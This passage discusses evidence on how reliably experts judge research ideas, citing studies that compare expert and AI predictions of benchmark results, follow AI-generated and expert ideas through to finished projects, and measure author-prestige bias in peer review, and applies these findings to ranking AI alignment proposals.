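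Studies of other AI research have come close to this design. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) asked experts in language technology which of two competing ideas had scored better in published tests. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while an AI system trained on earlier results was right 64.4% of the time. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or an AI model. Reviewers had preferred the AI's ideas before they were carried out. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared.

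We can infer from these studies that experts would also struggle to rank alignment proposals. The inference seems reasonable because researchers can get results from a language benchmark within weeks, while some alignment methods are meant for systems that nobody has built. It might not hold for proposals with a provable mistake, since one person who finds the mistake can show it to the rest.

A proposal's author may also affect how people judge it. In an experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022), more than 500 reviewers read the same finance paper, which a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. Rejection was recommended by 65% of reviewers who saw only the little-known author's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 23% of those who saw only the laureate's. At a computer science conference, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues (2017) found that reviewers who could see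 the authors' names were more likely to favour papers by famous researchers and from leading companies.

Neither experiment involved AI safety, so applying the results to deference in that field is again an inference. Famous authors may deserve some extra trust when a paper is hard to check, but Burgman and colleagues found that reputation was a poor guide to accuracy even when experts judged their own colleagues. Organisations could hide the names on proposals until reviewers have scored them, though in a small field many reviewers would recognise the author from the idea.
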